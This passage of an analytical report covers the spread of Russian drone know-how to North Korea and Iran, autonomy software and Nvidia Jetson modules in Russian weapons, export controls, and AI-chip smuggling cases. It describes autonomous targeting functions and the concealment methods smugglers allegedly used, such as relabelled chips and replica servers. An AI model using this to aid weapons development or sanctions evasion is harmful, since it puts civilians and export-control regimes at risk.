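Even with the know-how, North Korea would have to import or copy engines, antennas and chips, many of which Russia itself still buys from China. Trained people would make these parts more useful once they arrived.

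### Why this transfer is hard to control

UN resolutions already prohibit much of what Russia is doing. Mr. Sanctions' *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026), a copy of the eleven governments' announcement, cites resolutions 2375 and 2397 as banning the employment of North Korean workers. States had to send them home by the end of 2019. The arms embargo in resolution 1718 also covers training in how to make the banned weapons. Resolution 2270 restricts specialised training too, but it concerns nuclear weapons and the means of delivering them, and a drone with a 50 kg warhead is not obviously either.

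Russia gets around the employment ban by admitting the workers as students. *25 тисяч північнокорейців вручну збирають “шахеди” в Росії*, a Ukrainian summary of the monitoring team's findings, reports that nearly all who arrived in 2025 had student visas and that Russia is changing its laws so that people on these visas can earn money legally. Sergei Tkachuk, an organiser of the scheme, told The Insider that it was lawful because the North Koreans came for "work practice". Ryngaert, a law professor, dismissed this as an artificial construction for evading sanctions. The defence also creates a second legal problem, because people who come to a drone factory to learn are more clearly receiving weapons training than those who come only for wages.

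Export licensing does little here, because the government that would have to refuse the licence is the one inviting the workers. Other governments can count visas, photograph dormitories and punish recruiters. Cha and Kim want the US Treasury to sanction the companies and schools involved, according to The Insider's *Up to 12,000 North Koreans work under conditions of forced labor* (2026). But customs officers cannot inspect what a technician has learned, and nobody can take it back afterwards. The same is true of what an AI researcher has learned when they go home after several years at a foreign laboratory.

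Cha and Kim also propose an international investigation through the UN. Russia could veto it in the Security Council, as it vetoed the renewal of the North Korea expert panel in 2024. Ryngaert expects enforcement to come instead from individual states imposing their own sanctions.

### What North Korea has shown

North Korea is displaying more drones. On 29 October 2026 Kim Jong Un opened an exhibition of reconnaissance, multipurpose and one-way attack drones. AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026) reports that he called for "absolute superiority" in drone technology. A firing demonstration followed, with one-way attack drones, multipurpose drones, cruise missiles and a 600 mm rocket launcher. Xinhua's *Top DPRK leader attends drone technology exhibition* (2026), which relays North Korea's state news agency, lists these categories but gives no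 ranges, engines or production figures.

The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo covered the event more critically. Its article *북한 스텔스 무인기까지 공개…자폭드론 수백대, 실전 능력은?* (박, 2026) describes a stealth drone, hundreds of one-way attack drones and mock strikes on South Korean and American targets. 박 sees the exhibition as a sign that North Korea is steadily preparing for drone warfare, but questions whether it has the technology to use these drones in combat. A successful flight on a prepared range is weak evidence of how a drone would cope with jamming or how often it would fail.

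The attack drones that North Korea first tested publicly in August 2024 resembled Israel's Harop and Russia's smaller Lancet. The Harop has swept wings and a rear propeller, like the Shahed, but it carries a camera and can circle while an operator looks for a target. The test took place ten months before Budanov spoke of the agreement on Gerans, so these drones cannot be evidence that Russia kept its side of that agreement. North Korea may also have learned from Russian examples, since Russia reportedly gave Kim six drones when he visited in 2023.

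A drone that looked like a Geran would be more relevant. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation refers to several credible reports that North Korea is developing a long-range system, comparable to the Shahed-136, that could eventually threaten every major US base in Japan. But the foundation's source for Russian help with production is an article about Budanov's claim. Even a close lookalike would not prove Russian involvement, because other countries have copied the Shahed from wreckage. Matching parts or markings from a Russian factory, or documents like those leaked from Alabuga, would be much better evidence.

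Analysts also disagree about how far North Korean production has come. The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a South Korean state research body, thinks North Korea has entered mass production, mainly at the Banghyon aircraft factory and a second site near Pyongyang. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation counts at least two Saetbyol-4s, six Saetbyol-9s and six Kumsong-series attack drones among known drones, and thinks some of these systems are still prototypes. Outsiders can count only what they have seen, so the real total is probably higher. If they all work, the hundreds of drones in the Segye Ilbo headline would be a large increase.

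Seoul is taking the threat seriously in any case. On 2 November 2026 it opened a Defense Drone Agency to direct the armed forces' work on drones and drone defences (Park, 2026, *Seoul launches new drone development agency to counter North Korean advances*). The agency, which replaces an existing drone command, opened only four days after Kim's exhibition, so the planning must have started before it.

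A production line in North Korea based on Russian drones remains unproved. By October 2026, sixteen months had passed since Budanov's interview. Alabuga took five months from an initial agreement to its first deliveries, but it already had the halls and received drones in kit form. North Korea could be moving more slowly, or assembling drones inside an existing factory where satellite images would not show them. The agreement may also have produced little.

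### Russian drones for Iran

Iran had its own reason to want Russia's improvements after the United States and Israel attacked it in early 2026. Iran responded with large drone attacks on Israel, US bases and neighbouring Gulf states. On 25 March, Judah, Foy and colleagues (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *Russia Sending Drones to Iran, Western Intelligence Says* that, according to Western intelligence, Russia had nearly completed a shipment of drones to Iran. They expected deliveries to finish by the end of the month. They did not know which drones Russia was sending but thought the Geran-2 likely.

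Two days later the Associated Press (2026) reported from its own US and European official sources that the shipment included upgraded versions of the drones Iran had originally supplied. The British defence secretary, John Healey, accused Russia of sharing "tactics, training, and tech", according to Long War Journal's *Russia reportedly sending Iran drones for use against the US and Israel* (2026). Asked about the shipment, the Kremlin's spokesman said that many "fakes" were circulating but confirmed that Russia was continuing its dialogue with Iran's leaders, according to Awesome Capital's *Western Intel Says Russia Preparing Kamikaze Drone Shipment To Iran* (2026), a blog's account of the Financial Times story.

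RUSI's *Russia sending drones to Iran, western intelligence says* (2026) gives further evidence of the talks. It quotes Antonio Giustozzi, a researcher at the British defence institute, whose sources in Iran's Revolutionary Guards told him that discussions began immediately after the American and Israeli strikes.

The evidence is strongest for the talks, which several sources support. Officials from more than one government also described a shipment under way, but none of these March accounts establishes that the drones arrived or how many there were. UNITED24 Media reported that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said Russia had already transferred such drones for attacks on US forces. Wreckage in the Gulf with Alabuga's series letters would settle whether Russia had delivered drones. A Russian antenna in an Iranian-made drone would be weaker evidence, because Russia could have sent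 only the antenna.

Later reports do not establish that Russia has sent drones to Iran. The headline of Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* states that Alabuga has begun re-exporting drones to Iran, but the article says only that this is "reportedly" happening. Its satellite images show that the zone has grown, not that it exports drones. *Iran armed Russia with Shaheds* (Vivdych, 2026) reported in September that Iran wanted Russia's jet-powered Geran-5, but this does not show that Russia has agreed to deliver it.

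Iran can make ordinary Shaheds itself, so a shipment would be most useful if it contained better ones. Giustozzi thinks Iran is after "more advanced capabilities". Nicole Grajewski of the French university Sciences Po, quoted by UNITED24 Media, considers the Russian versions already better than Iran's because of their engines, navigation and resistance to jamming. Even a small batch could be valuable. Iran developed its copy of the Limbach engine after obtaining at most 34 originals, and a few dozen Gerans could let it study three years of Russian changes.

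Russia reportedly declined to give Iran the S-400 air-defence system for fear of further escalation with the United States. Drones are easier to share because Russia makes thousands a month and Iran already knows the basic design.

### Copies made without Iran's help

Countries with a capable aircraft industry can copy the Shahed without any agreement with Iran. The American company SpektreWorks developed the LUCAS, a one-way attack drone for the US military, after American engineers studied a captured Shahed. The LUCAS has the same general layout but is smaller, with a lighter warhead and a shorter range. It costs about $35,000, roughly in line with the usual estimates for the Shahed. The Pentagon displayed it in July 2025, and by December US forces had a squadron in the Middle East. They used it against Iran when the war began in 2026.

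China's Feilong-300D also has the Shahed's triangular wings and rear propeller. The resemblance alone does not show whether its designers worked from a captured drone, from photographs or from the same requirements. A Chinese manufacturer would need little outside help in any case, because Chinese companies already make many of the parts for Russia's Gerans.

The Houthis, by contrast, depend on Iran for the design and important parts of the Wa'id, their version of the Shahed-136. Western navies have repeatedly intercepted Iranian missile and drone parts on their way to Yemen. Such seizures can reduce how many drones the Houthis launch, even if many shipments get through.

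When a country with its own engineers and suppliers copies a drone, there is no comparable shipment to intercept. Iran could decide whether to supply Russia or the Houthis, but it had no say over the LUCAS. Once one-way attack drones are in regular use, some will fail to explode or come down largely intact, and the other side can take them apart.

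## Autonomy software and onboard AI processors

Autonomy software, which lets a drone navigate, recognise targets or steer without a human operator, is easier to copy than a Shahed. To copy the drone, a country needs an example to take apart and a factory to build its own. Anyone who has the software files can copy them exactly, and civilian developers have already published much of the code. But the software runs on physical computers, and investigators keep finding American ones in Russian weapons.

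### What the software does

CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), an event transcript, describes modules that engineers can attach to almost any drone. Each module has a chip and sometimes a camera, and can do several jobs. The chip analyses video on board, so the drone doesn't need a jammable link to a distant server.

Autonomy software can help a drone navigate without satellites. It compares the camera's view of the ground with stored photographs of known places. A match gives the drone's position, which the software uses to correct the errors that build up in inertial navigation.

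Developers train a neural network for target recognition on thousands of labelled pictures. In flight, the network marks objects in each video frame and gives each a category, such as "truck", and a score for how well the category fits.

Terminal guidance is simpler because the software doesn't have to identify objects. An operator picks an object on the screen, and the software follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. Jamming the radio link at this stage achieves little, because the drone no longer needs the operator.

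Coordination means several drones exchange information or keep each other in view so they can hold a formation or divide up targets. A fully autonomous drone may operate without coordination. Its operators set a destination and the types of target, and the software picks the specific object to hit.

### What Russia has used in combat

Russia uses terminal guidance more widely than any other form of autonomy. Every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a small attack drone made of foam and plywood, has basic terminal guidance, according to Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026). The software locks on to a moving object that stands out from its background. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the more expensive Lancet.

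The evidence on whether the Lancet steers itself during its final approach is mixed. One operator said in an interview that a program he called "Ira" takes over at that stage. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet attacking a naval drone told CSIS that the Lancet's flight path looked more like human steering.

The best evidence for camera navigation comes from Molniya drones that attacked the city of Zaporizhzhia in 2026. The New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that the computer in one of them was not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said they found terrain images on it and code showing which types of target the drone could recognise, such as propane tanks.

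That drone killed three civilians on 6 July. Its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, and investigators think its software then chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. The drone hit a wall instead. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the article, gives other reasons for calling the attack autonomous: the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But the evidence about the fatal drone rests on the Ukrainian investigators' account.

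Bondar told the newspaper that these would be the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with such a system. Autonomous drones had probably killed people before. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a New Scientist report that ten Ukrainian quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in a test two years earlier.

Bondar also considers the V2U, a Russian attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kg, very likely to be fully autonomous. The strongest reason is that the examples Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem. A May 2025 incident in the report is weaker evidence. Seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route, circled over a gathering of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. But an operator could have redirected them, because V2Us recovered that June and July still had mobile-network modems.

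Coordination is the least certain of these functions. V2Us have distinctive markings on their wings and fly at different heights, and they reportedly scatter and regroup after losing one of their group. Bondar infers that they may recognise each other by camera, but says this is unconfirmed. The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, including a large combat drone that would direct up to ten small ones. Bondar found no evidence that it had ever fielded them. Russia readily tries out unfinished weapons in combat, so the swarms probably do not work yet.

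Long-range Gerans with cameras seem to rely mainly on human control, since CSIS describes operators redirecting them over the mesh radio network. Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio specialist, has reported a variant that can keep following a target once an operator selects it. The Public's *Russia is deploying new ‘Geran-Siker’ drones* notes that Ukrainian military intelligence has confirmed only some of that drone's technical features.

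### The computers and cameras in the wreckage

Nvidia's Jetson modules are small computers for robots, cameras and student projects, and many cost only a few hundred dollars. The table lists some of the weapons in which Ukraine has found them, along with two cameras with built-in image recognition.

| Weapon | Component | What it appears to do |
|---|---|---|
| V2U attack drone | Jetson Orin | navigate by terrain images, search for and choose targets |
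| Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia | Jetson Orin | the same |
| Klin attack drone | Jetson TX2 | acquire targets automatically |
| Shahed-136, MS series | Jetson Orin Nano | process images; degree of autonomy unclear |
| S-71 Monochrome cruise missile | Jetson Orin | unknown |
| Geran-4 | Honpho TS130C-01 camera | recognise objects, measure distance |
| Gerbera decoy | Viewpro A40 Pro camera | detect and track objects, according to its maker |

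Levytska's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals components of Russia's new AI-powered Klin drone* (2026) is the source for the details of the Klin. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025) identifies the Shahed's computer as a developer kit, which Nvidia sells for building prototypes. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) shows that Nvidia modules had been found in several types of strike weapon by late November.

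A Jetson in the wreckage does not prove that a weapon chose its own target. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) says only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. The MS-series Shahed also had a radio modem and equipment for sending video, according to Ukrinform's *New deadly Shaheds now fitted with camera, AI*, so an operator could have been involved. The Molniyas from Zaporizhzhia are stronger evidence because investigators could read the software and found no means of remote control.

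Bondar counted 705 components relevant to AI in Ukraine's database of parts from Russian drones. American companies accounted for 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory, and Chinese companies for less than 9% of all the components. These figures are based on where the companies have their headquarters, but China is still the main route by which such parts reach Russia.

The count also includes every processor that could in theory run AI, but many of the 465 could probably not analyse video at a useful speed. More than a fifth came from Swiss companies, and the largest chipmaker based in Switzerland, STMicroelectronics, is best known for microcontrollers, the simple chips that run motors and flight controls. The Jetsons are a much smaller group and a better guide to what the drones can do.

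### Where the software comes from

A Russian developer can start with ArduPilot or PX4, free open-source autopilots whose code anyone may download and change. They keep an aircraft stable, follow a planned route and accept steering commands from another computer on board. Farmers, surveyors, hobbyists and armed forces use them. The Klin has an Australian flight controller, the Cube Orange, that can run either program, although Ukrainian intelligence has not said which software it found there.

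Image recognition is available in the same way. Bondar reports that the V2U runs a version of YOLOv5, a neural network that the company Ultralytics published in 2020. The ready-made network recognises 80 kinds of everyday objects, including people, cars and lorries, and a developer can retrain it on other pictures with an ordinary graphics card. One of its small versions takes up about 14 megabytes. Bondar describes the V2U's recognition as based on contrast, shape and motion rather than categories, which is odd because YOLOv5 normally assigns objects to categories.

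Russian companies also develop their own software. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, has a program called IRRA that is used to inspect energy sites and detect fires and floods from the air. Bondar thinks it is the same software that the Lancet operator called "Ira". If so, civilian customers have been paying for and helping to test software that the army also uses.

Chinese suppliers sell cameras with target recognition built in, so a buyer does not need to understand the software. OSMP (2025) notes that Viewpro offers to adapt its camera's recognition software to "target characteristics" that a client provides. One such camera, recovered from a downed Gerbera drone, still held footage of its own test, which Euromaidan Press' *A Russian drone caught filming its own camera test* (2025) traces to a factory in Shenzhen.

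Customs officers could in principle stop the camera, but they could not stop a download of YOLOv5, and no seller is involved who could report a suspicious order. Russia would keep its copies even if Ultralytics withdrew the program. Software can also spread by capture. Iran took several years to turn a few dozen German engines into a copy it could advertise, but anyone who recovers an unencrypted computer can copy its files within minutes. Encryption would prevent this, but the computer from Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted.

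### Which rules apply

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, covers software specially designed or modified for military drones. It also covers software for operating certain long-endurance civilian drones. The arrangement is voluntary and works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block additions to its control lists. China, Iran and North Korea are not members.

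US arms rules go further on coordination by explicitly covering flight-control systems that let drones swarm, including those that coordinate targeting between armed drones. A company that developed such a system in the United States would need government approval to export it.

In January 2020 the US Commerce Department tried something narrower and more unusual, a control on a type of AI software. It required a licence to export certain programs for analysing satellite and aerial images to any country except Canada. To fall under the rule, a program had to be specially designed to train a neural network for this work and have four features:

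- a graphical interface for marking objects in the images
- a step that evens out differences in scale, colour and rotation
- training of the network on the marked samples
- use of the trained network to find similar objects

The rule did not cover a program without the graphical interface. On a plain reading, it also did not cover a finished network without the training software, although the finished network is what a drone carries. The department put the rule in a temporary category for items on which it hopes to reach agreement with other countries, and later extended the rule.

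Most published code falls outside these rules. The US exemption for published code covers the standard versions of ArduPilot, PX4 and YOLOv5, and the Wassenaar lists have a similar exemption. If Russian engineers then adapt the code for a weapon in Russia, their work involves no export that Western governments could control.

US arms rules exempt published code, but an American still needs approval to help a foreign military develop a weapon, even if all the information involved is public. This requirement doesn't apply to experts who aren't American.

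CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software combining data from many sensors and selecting targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Even a strict control on drone software could miss such programs, because many of them run on the ground and resemble ordinary data analysis.

### Data, footage or processors

Good training data is scarcer than code. Public image collections contain many pictures of cars but few of camouflaged air-defence launchers seen from above. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* emphasises that AI drones also need considerable computing power and long testing in varied conditions.

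However, Russia gathers its own data over Ukraine. Bondar reports that ZALA appears to have retrained the Lancet's networks on larger image sets, probably including many types of Western equipment. Kronshtadt offers a system that retrains recognition software with pictures from the customer's own drones. Developers can also use simulated images. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert quoted by Kramer, described the drone that killed the three civilians as "trained in virtual reality".

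Western export controls can therefore do little about Russia's data. Ukraine and its allies can protect their own combat footage, but Russia could still share its recordings, or a network trained on them, with Iran or North Korea. Russia's developers would learn less from each attack if its drones were fully autonomous, because a drone without a radio link sends back no video of what it hit or missed.

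Processors are a better point of control than software because Russia needs a new one for every drone it uses up. US rules already require a licence to send Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules to Russia, even though they are far below the performance limits for data-centre AI chips. Nvidia told a newspaper that it does not sell the Jetson in Russia, but that resellers offer it widely.

Fitting a $300 module to each of 2,200 Molniyas would cost only about $660,000 a month. If resellers charged four times the normal price, as Chinese suppliers on average charged Russia for high-priority goods in 2025, each module would cost about $900 more. That would add a little over 1% to the cost of a $70,000 Geran. It would matter much more for the Molniya, whose first version reportedly cost only about $300 in total.

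That price also suggests that the first Molniyas did not use a Jetson for their basic terminal guidance. The system that Beskrestnov reported on a Geran runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer. A shortage of Jetsons would so be more likely to limit drones that choose their own targets than drones that follow a target chosen by an operator. In a shortage, Russia might turn to Chinese cameras with built-in processors, perhaps with worse results.

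Bondar calls the problem of restricting Russia's access to onboard AI large and complex. Ukrainian intelligence is somewhat more hopeful. It thinks Russia still cannot fully replace foreign high-tech parts, and it publishes what it finds to help other governments cut off the supply (Levytska 2026, *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*). Tracing individual modules to resellers could make those modules harder to get and more expensive.

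### Iran and North Korea

Iran may have put a Jetson in a Shahed before Russia did. The evidence is a drone marked MS001, which Ukraine shot down in its Sumy region in June 2025. Militarnyi's *Russia Receives Upgraded Shahed-136 Drone With Thermal Guidance* reports that its materials and electronics suggest it was made in Iran, although Iran and Russia may have made some of the changes together. The U.S. Army's *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025) describes captured Iranian drones as able to navigate autonomously despite jamming. The MS001's hardware fits that description, but no public test shows how well it worked.

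Iran and Russia signed a memorandum on AI in 2025, but Bondar considers Iran's role in the later upgrades unclear. The technology may now be returning to Iran. Bondar cites reports from 2026 that Iran attacked the United Arab Emirates with a Geran-2 made at the Izhevsk plant. If the reports are correct, at least some Russian drones reached Iran, along with any software on board. Accounts of a shipment in March of that year had not established whether any drones arrived.

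North Korea has made larger claims with less evidence. At the drone exhibition in October 2026, Kim Jong Un called for faster development of drones and AI for military use, according to The Korea Herald's *North Korea displays drones, missiles as Kim Jong-un urges AI weapons push* (2026). State media reported that drones and cruise missiles had hit an island target with 100% accuracy. Hitting a fixed target does not require AI, so the demonstration shows little about autonomy. North Korea has recently tested a guided torpedo and a hypersonic missile that supposedly use AI, but outsiders have not examined either.

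In December 2025 the U.S. Army judged that Kim's earlier announcements about AI weapons were probably mostly propaganda. It found no evidence that North Korea had offered such weapons to Russia, but thought the war could speed up North Korea's own work. Russian software would be easier to pass on than the rest of a Geran. A technician returning from Alabuga could carry it on a memory card, though North Korea would still need processors and cameras to use it.

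## Smuggling of AI chips

Unlike the cheap Jetson modules found in Russian drones, the data-centre chips that train large AI models cost roughly $30,000 each, and a developer needs thousands of them. The United States has tried for four years to keep these chips from China, but smugglers have probably brought in hundreds of thousands. There is very little public evidence that such chips have reached Russia, Iran or North Korea.

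### Why AI chips look easier to control

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Advanced chip production therefore depends on a few companies based in the United States or countries that cooperate with it, whereas Russia's drone engines come from China.

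The high price of AI chips also makes them easier to control. A server with eight chips costs about $250,000, so its seller can afford far more checking than a seller of cheap drone parts. But the high price also makes smuggling profitable. In one case listed in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a broker bought about 2,000 chips for $50 million and resold them for $103 million, a gross profit of more than $25,000 per chip.

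Data centres are hard to hide. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need up to 7 megawatts before cooling. Large systems also break down, and Nvidia says it does not service diverted ones. But selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so smugglers need to hide them only until they cross the border. Visits from the manufacturer do not always catch smuggled chips either. Nvidia staff inspected one Chinese company's $120 million order because of its size, to check that the equipment was properly installed, but Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips in that order as smuggled.

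### US controls from 2022 to 2026

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | licences required to send China chips above set limits on computing speed and chip-to-chip connections |
| October–November 2023 | limits redrawn to catch chips designed around them; licences also required for Chinese-headquartered firms abroad |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets out worldwide licensing and a control on some model weights |
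| April 2025 | licences required for Nvidia's H20 |
| May 2025 | government announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | government lifts the H20 restriction; China then restricts H20 imports itself |
| January 2026 | case-by-case review of H200 sales to China |
| November 2026 | new controls on remote access and on exports to five more countries; AI Diffusion Rule mostly repealed |

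The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, revised its first rule on AI chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The main measure became "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, well above the main limit of 4,800. Because the measure doesn't count the speed of connections between chips, slowing them down, as Nvidia had done with the A800, no longer helped a chip avoid the controls.

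Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about half the limit. Between its introduction in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025, China legally imported almost $18 billion worth, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. That is a third of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in by the end of 2025.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have extended licensing worldwide, largely to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. Industry and allied governments objected, and the Trump administration dropped it before most of it took effect.

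The US then loosened its policy on direct sales to China. On 8 December 2025, President Trump signalled that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) reports that prosecutors announced the same day that they had broken up a ring smuggling H200s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January. Under the conditions published in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to US customers, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

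Supporters of such sales argue that selling the chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology and reduces the incentive to smuggle. Opponents reply that it gives China the computing power the controls are supposed to deny it. How many chips China gets this way also depends on Beijing, which had already restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed its sale to China again.

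### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that smugglers had brought China computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. Epoch AI counts an older A100 as about a third of an H100 and a newer B200 as about two and a half.

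The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists reported as smuggled in 2024 and 2025, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduces this figure to allow for false or exaggerated reports and for chips that never arrived. It then scales the result up to include undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25%.

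Suppose the known smuggling cases brought China chips equivalent to 150,000 H100s. If those cases were 25% of all smuggling, the total would be 600,000. If they were 10%, it would be 1.5 million, and if they were 80%, it would be fewer than 190,000. Epoch AI's full calculation gives a median of about 530,000 and a similarly wide range. The 25% figure rests partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

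The other calculation starts with the black market inside China, where reporters for The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times found roughly 70 to 100 distributors in 2024. Epoch AI multiplies a range for the number of sellers by a range for each seller's annual sales, about 200 to 12,000 chips, and adds an allowance for buyers who don't use middlemen. The result is about 700,000 H100 equivalents.

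Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two calculations, giving more weight to the first. Averaging narrows the range and, because both distributions have long upper tails, raises the median. But the calculations are not fully independent, since both use investigative reporting, sometimes about the same chips, so the range may understate the true uncertainty.

Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged diversion. The larger is the Supermicro case, now before a New York court. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000 of them. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted, but allows that none may have reached China. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*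 (2026) shows that a criminal investigation was under way but no charges had been brought as of 1 December 2026.

Two earlier estimates were lower. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made one for 2024, and Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended their work to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100 equivalents | 90% interval, H100 equivalents |
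|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method. The estimates differ mainly in which chips they assume were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes more of the powerful new B200s and B300s. It estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their computing power tripled.

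Epoch AI counts only chips that physically entered China. Its estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and it does not cover Russia, Iran or North Korea.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The ring that prosecutors exposed in December 2025 used false paperwork to hide the chips. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. More than $50 million of the funding came by wire transfer from China.

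The government has also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. Prosecutors allege that Gong's associates bought chips through front buyers who claimed the customers were in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. Warehouse workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN", and the shipping papers described the goods as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly told inspectors not to mention China. The charges were unproven when the government announced them.

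The $160 million includes failed smuggling attempts. At about $30,000 per chip, that sum would buy more than 5,000 chips, but Epoch AI counts only 1,776 that reached China, based on the plea deal. The government seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, so enforcement stopped a substantial share of the trade in this case.

### The Supermicro case

The Supermicro case is far larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked for the company in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The company is not a defendant.

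*Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) describes the alleged scheme. A company in Southeast Asia ordered servers, supposedly for its own use, and became one of Supermicro's largest customers. It then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to buyers in China. Before one tightening of US rules, Liaw allegedly texted an executive at the Southeast Asian company, "We need to speed these up before ..."

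When Supermicro's compliance staff scheduled an audit for August 2025, Sun and Chang allegedly filled warehouses with non-working replicas of the missing servers. The audit recorded 2,107 units. The replicas were allegedly used again when a Commerce Department officer came to inspect that December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers. Prosecutors say Sun then answered the officer's questions while posing as an employee of the buyer's law firm.

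Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Sun's plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan.

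The plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish Liaw's role or the number of chips. The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the Southeast Asian company bought. Prosecutors say that most of the servers ended up in China, but Epoch AI notes that they explicitly traced only $510 million worth there, from April and May 2025.

### Attempts that failed

Company checks and law enforcement have disrupted some smuggling attempts. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three people accused of trying to buy 750 servers for $170 million in 2023 through sham customers in Thailand. Prosecutors say a supplier's compliance controls blocked the purchase, and a second order for 500 servers also fell through. In a Florida case, 400 A100s reached China through a fake property company, but the authorities disrupted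 two further shipments of newer chips.

Such cases support the view that controls at a bottleneck can work, because the would-be smugglers had to deal with a handful of large suppliers. A supplier can refuse suspicious outsiders, but in the Supermicro case the alleged conspirators included people inside the supplier, which shows the limits of such controls.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

The most concrete report of AI chips going to Russia concerns Shreya Life Sciences, a drug company in Mumbai. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported, from trade records, that the company had shipped 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August of that year, worth about $300 million. Each server can hold eight AI chips, such as H100s, so Russia received about 8,900 chips if every server was full. The average price of $270,000 per server is consistent with full servers. The buyers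 were trading companies, so the records do not show who used the servers or for what.

That would be little more than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for China, but a large amount for Russia. The three supercomputers that the Russian technology company Yandex had on the 2021 list of the world's fastest contained about 3,800 A100s in total, equivalent to roughly 1,200 H100s. The Indian shipments could have supplied seven times that computing power. But Yandex's machines are only part of Russia's capacity, and the figure is five years old.

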